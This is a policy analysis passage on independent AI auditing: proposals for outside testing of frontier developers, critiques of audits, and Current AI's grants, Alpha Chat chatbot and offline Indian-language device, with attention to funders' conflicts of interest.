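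Their proposal covers weapons and cyberattacks, but also emotional dependence on AI and self-harm, where it overlaps with accountability auditing. It leaves out companies that only deploy other people's models, so it would not cover the city. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. This is true of claims about why a system fails or how it will behave in future, but less so of harm that has already happened. The benefits auditor can prove that the software wrongly rejected 24 people without knowing how its supplier trained it.

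### The 2026 proposals for outside testing

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes audits of frontier developers, in January 2026. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* says the institute aims to make these audits "effective and universal". Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) summarizes its message as a demand that AI companies stop grading their own homework.

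It raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage hopes that insurers and business customers will demand audits even if governments don't. Insurers may well demand them if audits help them set premiums. But insurers care about losses they might have to cover, and a wrongly rejected benefit claim may never lead to such a loss.

Anthropic has moved towards the same idea. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. This goes further than the laws in California and New York, whose weaknesses Rozenshtein and Brundage discussed in April in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (2026). Under Anthropic's plan, however, the developer would still choose the evaluator. In June, Anthropic's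 chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

A mandatory test can still have little effect. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed US framework that would require CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The framework would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

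The institute also questioned the plan to build a private industry of assessors from scratch. It argued that government assessors could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues reply that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep pace with the technology, and that private auditors under public supervision would spread power more widely. The institute has the better argument for five companies, provided the government pays for the staff. But government inspectors could hardly examine every welfare office, hospital and employer that uses AI, so accountability audits will need private and non-profit auditors regardless of who tests the frontier models.

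In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. These powers would solve much of the access problem and add a serious consequence for failure. The proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had already objected to Amodei's earlier essay on the subject, asking whether the industry should police itself and noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf's concern about self-policing doesn't apply to a government power to block training, but it is a good reason to keep developers from writing the tests or choosing the testers.

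Governments have also asked for more than they have so far agreed to. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the weaker Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in which they accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

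But they promise outside testing only "where appropriate", and they set no deadlines or common risk limits. Without common limits, a company can argue that testing isn't appropriate for its next model. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Whether audits protect the companies

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, argues that audits can entrench the companies they examine. Auditors usually treat harm as a fault to repair and assume the system should exist. Suppose the supplier corrects its translated form, cuts wrongful rejections to 4% for everyone and advertises the successful audit to other cities. The audit would then have strengthened the supplier's position without anyone asking whether software should reject benefit claims at all.

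Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, list a competitive advantage for developers that pass as one of the benefits. They hope this advantage will reward companies that are actually safer, and it may if the audits are hard to pass. If the audits are easy to pass, a large company can buy a certificate that a small rival can't afford.

The effect of an audit depends on the law around it. If the auditor has a legal right to the files, the supplier can't reserve access for friendly auditors. If the auditor must publish, the charity can use the findings in its clients' appeals. And if a regulator can suspend the software, the supplier may have to do more than promise to improve after a bad result. There is some evidence that outside scrutiny works even without all these legal provisions. Ojewale and colleagues note that early external audits of facial recognition and criminal risk scores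 fuelled campaigns, which sometimes led to changes in the systems.

But better access won't help if the terms of the audit rule out the most important recommendation. Ojewale and colleagues warn that internal audits in particular can exclude remedies such as abolishing a system. The benefits auditor should therefore be free to recommend that the city have caseworkers decide claims again.

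## What Current AI has funded and built

Current AI awarded its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after its launch, and part of the money is for tools to audit AI systems. It has also built a chatbot and helped build a pocket device for Indian languages. Both are open enough to make an audit easier, though Current AI doesn't appear to have commissioned one.

### A new chief executive and a new structure

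Current AI spent most of its first year without a permanent leader. It announced an interim committee on 13 May 2025 and a search for an "initial CEO" on 16 July. In the job announcement, Current AI described what it funded as "open infrastructure, trusted data, & people-first tools". The first two items match the aims of openness and data, but no item clearly matches accountability.

Ayah Bdeir took over as chief executive in January 2026. She had led AI strategy at Mozilla and had earlier founded littleBits, which made snap-together electronics for children. She explained her plans in a podcast interview, which Graham transcribed in *Open Source Is Mischief*.

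Her strategy, "fund, build, bridge", has replaced the programme areas of 2025. Under Fund, Current AI gives grants to people who create public-interest technology. Under Build, it works with others to assemble a full "stack", meaning all the layers of an AI product from hardware to applications. Under Bridge, it aims to turn these separate projects into a movement.

Audit and Accountability used to be its own programme, but none of the three new lines of work is dedicated to it. A group that wants to develop an audit tool would apply under Fund, and Granted AI suggests that work on standards belongs under Bridge. Granted AI also reports that components made under Build must be "auditable", which is a sensible design requirement but doesn't ensure that anyone will audit them.

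Bdeir cares about accountability, mainly as a reason for openness. Police forces, immigration departments and armies already use AI, she said, and nobody can examine its mistakes if the system is closed. But she doubts that safety alone will persuade anyone to pay for openness: "You have to sell the medicine with the sugar." For now the selling point is sovereignty, because many governments worry about relying on American technology companies. This probably helps with fundraising, but a government that mainly wants its own chatbot may be satisfied once the chatbot works, even if nobody has audited it.

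### The first grants

The $3.2 million went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, according to The Next Web. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous people's data inside their Amazon territory, and audit tools.

The audit grant reportedly went to the African Internet Rights Alliance, a network of digital rights groups, to develop tools for auditing AI systems across Africa. The recipient's name comes from a machine-written news article, so it is less certain than the total. Current AI does not seem to have published the grant's size, the methods the alliance will use or any finished tool.

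| Money | Amount | Share of commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year goal | $2.5 billion | – |
| Committed by funders | $400 million | 100% |
| First grants | $3.2 million | 0.8% |
| Audit tools, if the four grants were equal | $0.8 million | 0.2% |

Current AI's total spending is higher than the 0.8%, because it also includes salaries and products. The recipients may have received less than that so far, since funders often pay grants in instalments. If about half of the $400 million is for grants, as All Global News reported at the launch, Current AI would have to award another $3.2 million every month for about five years to use up that half.

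Bdeir rejects the idea that $3.2 million is too little to matter. She told TechCrunch that scale is "not always the measure" and that thinking otherwise is "the Big Tech paradigm". She has a point about audits. The auditor of the city's benefits software needed only 200 case files from each group to expose the faulty form, and reviewing them would cost far less than training a model. But the auditor would have to return whenever the supplier changed the software, and might need a lawyer if the city withheld its files, so a small grant can run out after the first audit.

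Few existing audit tools help discover harms, but digital rights groups are well placed to do so because people already bring them complaints. The alliance could, for example, write software that asks a chatbot in English, Swahili and Hausa how to register to vote, and logs the wrong answers. It wouldn't need the chatbot company's permission. But it would need a bank's records to find out whether the bank's software unfairly refuses loans to Hausa speakers, and Current AI can't give it the right to see those records.

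### What the partners fund separately

The Ford Foundation, one of Current AI's core partners, was funding the alliance long before Current AI existed. A Ford Foundation (2021) grant of $130,000 paid for technical support, policy analysis and training for the alliance and its members. A second Ford Foundation (2022) grant of $300,000 paid for documentation, communications and help building the field. Both grants went through a company called Akijul. In April 2025, a third Ford Foundation (2025) grant of $350,000 went to Article 19 Eastern Africa, a freedom of expression group, for networking and collective action among the alliance's members and allies.

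These grants total $780,000, almost a quarter of Current AI's first round. Ford didn't earmark any of them for audit tools, but they helped sustain the network now expected to build some. The third grant ends in December 2026, so the alliance may soon depend more on Current AI unless Ford renews its support.

The MacArthur and Ford foundations also belong to Humanity AI, which Granted AI describes as a separate $500 million coalition of American foundations focused on domestic AI policy. Its budget is larger than Current AI's commitments, so counting its grants as Current AI's would greatly exaggerate what Current AI has done. If MacArthur pays for an audit in Chicago from its own budget or through Humanity AI, the audit is evidence of MacArthur's interest in accountability but is not part of Current AI's record.

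### What outsiders can inspect in Alpha Chat

Current AI launched Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot, in Geneva in July 2026. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, put it together in seven weeks. It is the first result of AI Potluck, a twelve-month project. The project's website, *AI built and owned by the public*, describes the goal as an easy-to-use product made "entirely out of open source components".

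Their contributions included a model, computing power and safety tooling. The Next Web doesn't name the supplier of the safety tooling. An auditor would want to know, because the supplier would be among the first people they would ask for an explanation if the chatbot answered a dangerous question about self-harm or refused a harmless one in Arabic.

The model is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It is unusually open, since many "open" models come without their training data. EPFL's *Apertus* lists the model's training data, training recipes, architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as accessible to anyone.

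Current AI chose Apertus after an "independent evaluation" of open models, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. The evaluation considered where each model's data came from, how open the model was, how its makers governed it and how well it handled different languages. These criteria are reasonable for choosing a supplier, but none directly covers how often a model gives false or dangerous advice. EPFL does not name the evaluator, give the results or mention a test of the finished chatbot.

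| Part of Alpha Chat | What is open to users or outsiders | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Architecture, weights, training data and recipes | The version and settings in use |
| "Transparent view" | The tools at work during a chat | Records of many people's chats |
| Energy display | The energy a user has spent | The measurement boundary |
| One-click deletion | A way to erase all of one's data | Chats from users who agree to keep them |

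The energy display is the closest Current AI has come to building the impact measurement it promised, and few chatbots offer anything like it. As with Google's figures, its value depends on what energy use it counts, which EPFL doesn't explain.

One-click deletion is good for privacy but can make an audit harder. A user who receives bad medical advice may erase the only record of it. An auditor could recruit volunteers who agree to save their chats, but they may not use the chatbot the way other users do.

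EPFL also reports that Alpha Chat doesn't present itself as a person or encourage people to stay as long as possible. An auditor could test both claims, for instance by counting how often the chatbot says it has feelings, or how often it asks another question after a user says goodbye.

By the end of October, AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* had introduced version 0.2 under the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules.", so results for the July version might already be out of date.

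### Auditing a device that works offline

Current AI and the Indian government's language unit developed Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Its design is open source, so others can inspect it and build on it.

Working offline helps keep people's data private. It probably also means there is no central log of the device's mistakes, so an auditor would have to collect examples from its users. Corrections are slower too, because someone has to install the new software on each device.

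Testing each of the 22 languages with a sample of 200, the size used in the benefits audit, would take 4,400 questions. Spreading only 200 questions across all of them would leave about nine per language, too few to tell whether the device works well in Hindi but badly in a smaller language.

Even 4,400 correct answers wouldn't show that the device helps anyone. The Next Web's article opens with a farmer in rural India who photographs a dying plant and can't look it up in her own language. To measure the effect of a tool meant for her, researchers would have to compare the crop losses of farmers who had it with those of similar farmers who didn't.

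### Why openness doesn't amount to an audit

Bdeir has tried something like an audit herself. She asked an image generator for a flyer for an Iftar dinner, the meal that ends each day's fast during Ramadan. The hummus was orange, the plates were small and nearly empty, and there was no water for people who had fasted all day. She spent about a day trying to work out where the errors came from, and blames Western images of the Arab world in the training data.

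With open access to that data, she could have checked her explanation without asking the company for permission, by searching for pictures labelled "Iftar" and counting how many showed a real one. But she would still have had to notice the problem, know what a proper Iftar looks like and spend a day investigating. She would then have needed someone with the power to make the company fix it.

Much of the system around an open model can also remain closed. If the city's benefits software ran on Apertus, an auditor could read all the training data without finding the faulty question about rent, which is on the city's own form, or the wrongful rejections, which would be in the city's files. EPFL makes a similar distinction when it says that it doesn't operate Alpha Chat or manage its user data. An audit of Apertus could therefore support an audit of Alpha Chat but couldn't replace it.

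After the Iftar episode, once she was at Current AI, Bdeir created a grant programme called Culture Preservation for AI that preserves and enriches cultures. The programme may well lead to better pictures of Iftar, but it also fits Birhane's complaint that funders respond to AI's failings by paying for more AI. The audit tools in the first round of grants are a welcome exception.

### When funders may be the ones under audit

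Google and Salesforce both sell AI products that Current AI's grantees might want to audit. Bdeir says the backers don't expect a financial return: "They're not investors, they're funders." That addresses the concern about profiting from grants, but a company can still have an interest in the results of an audit it helps fund.

If the African Internet Rights Alliance found that Google's assistant gave wrong voting information twice as often in Hausa as in English, Google would have a reason to want a milder report, and the alliance would have a reason to stay on good terms with a fund that Google supports. Even if nobody at Google intervened, the alliance might decide to audit a different company.

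Auditors of frontier models have the same difficulty, often to a greater degree. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the field's independence. Current AI takes money from companies, but also from foundations and governments. France gave €100 million, about a quarter of the commitments. But governments use AI to assess welfare claims and police borders, so they might not welcome every audit either.

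Current AI's own products create another conflict of interest, because a grantee that audited Alpha Chat would be auditing its own funder and so would not be independent. Some of Current AI's early supporters also work on its products. Hugging Face and the Japanese developer Sakana AI were "supporters" at the launch, according to Fortune (2025). Hugging Face then contributed to Alpha Chat, and Sakana signed a deal with Current AI to build an open stack for Japanese and for communities in the Global South. Such collaboration is normal for a partnership, and it may be how Current AI built the chatbot in seven weeks.

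Neither Bdeir's interview nor The Next Web's article mentions a safeguard against these conflicts. Some would be easy to introduce. Current AI could let an outside panel choose which audits to fund, guarantee auditors several years' payment whatever they find, and bar funders from seeing a report before publication.

Clear rules for awarding grants would help too. Granted AI reports that Current AI publishes no eligibility criteria or application deadlines, and advises applicants to treat it as "relationship-driven funding". This is a weakness for audits, although it may work well enough for language datasets. A group whose proposal to examine Google was rejected would have no way to know whether the reason was its methods or its choice of subject.
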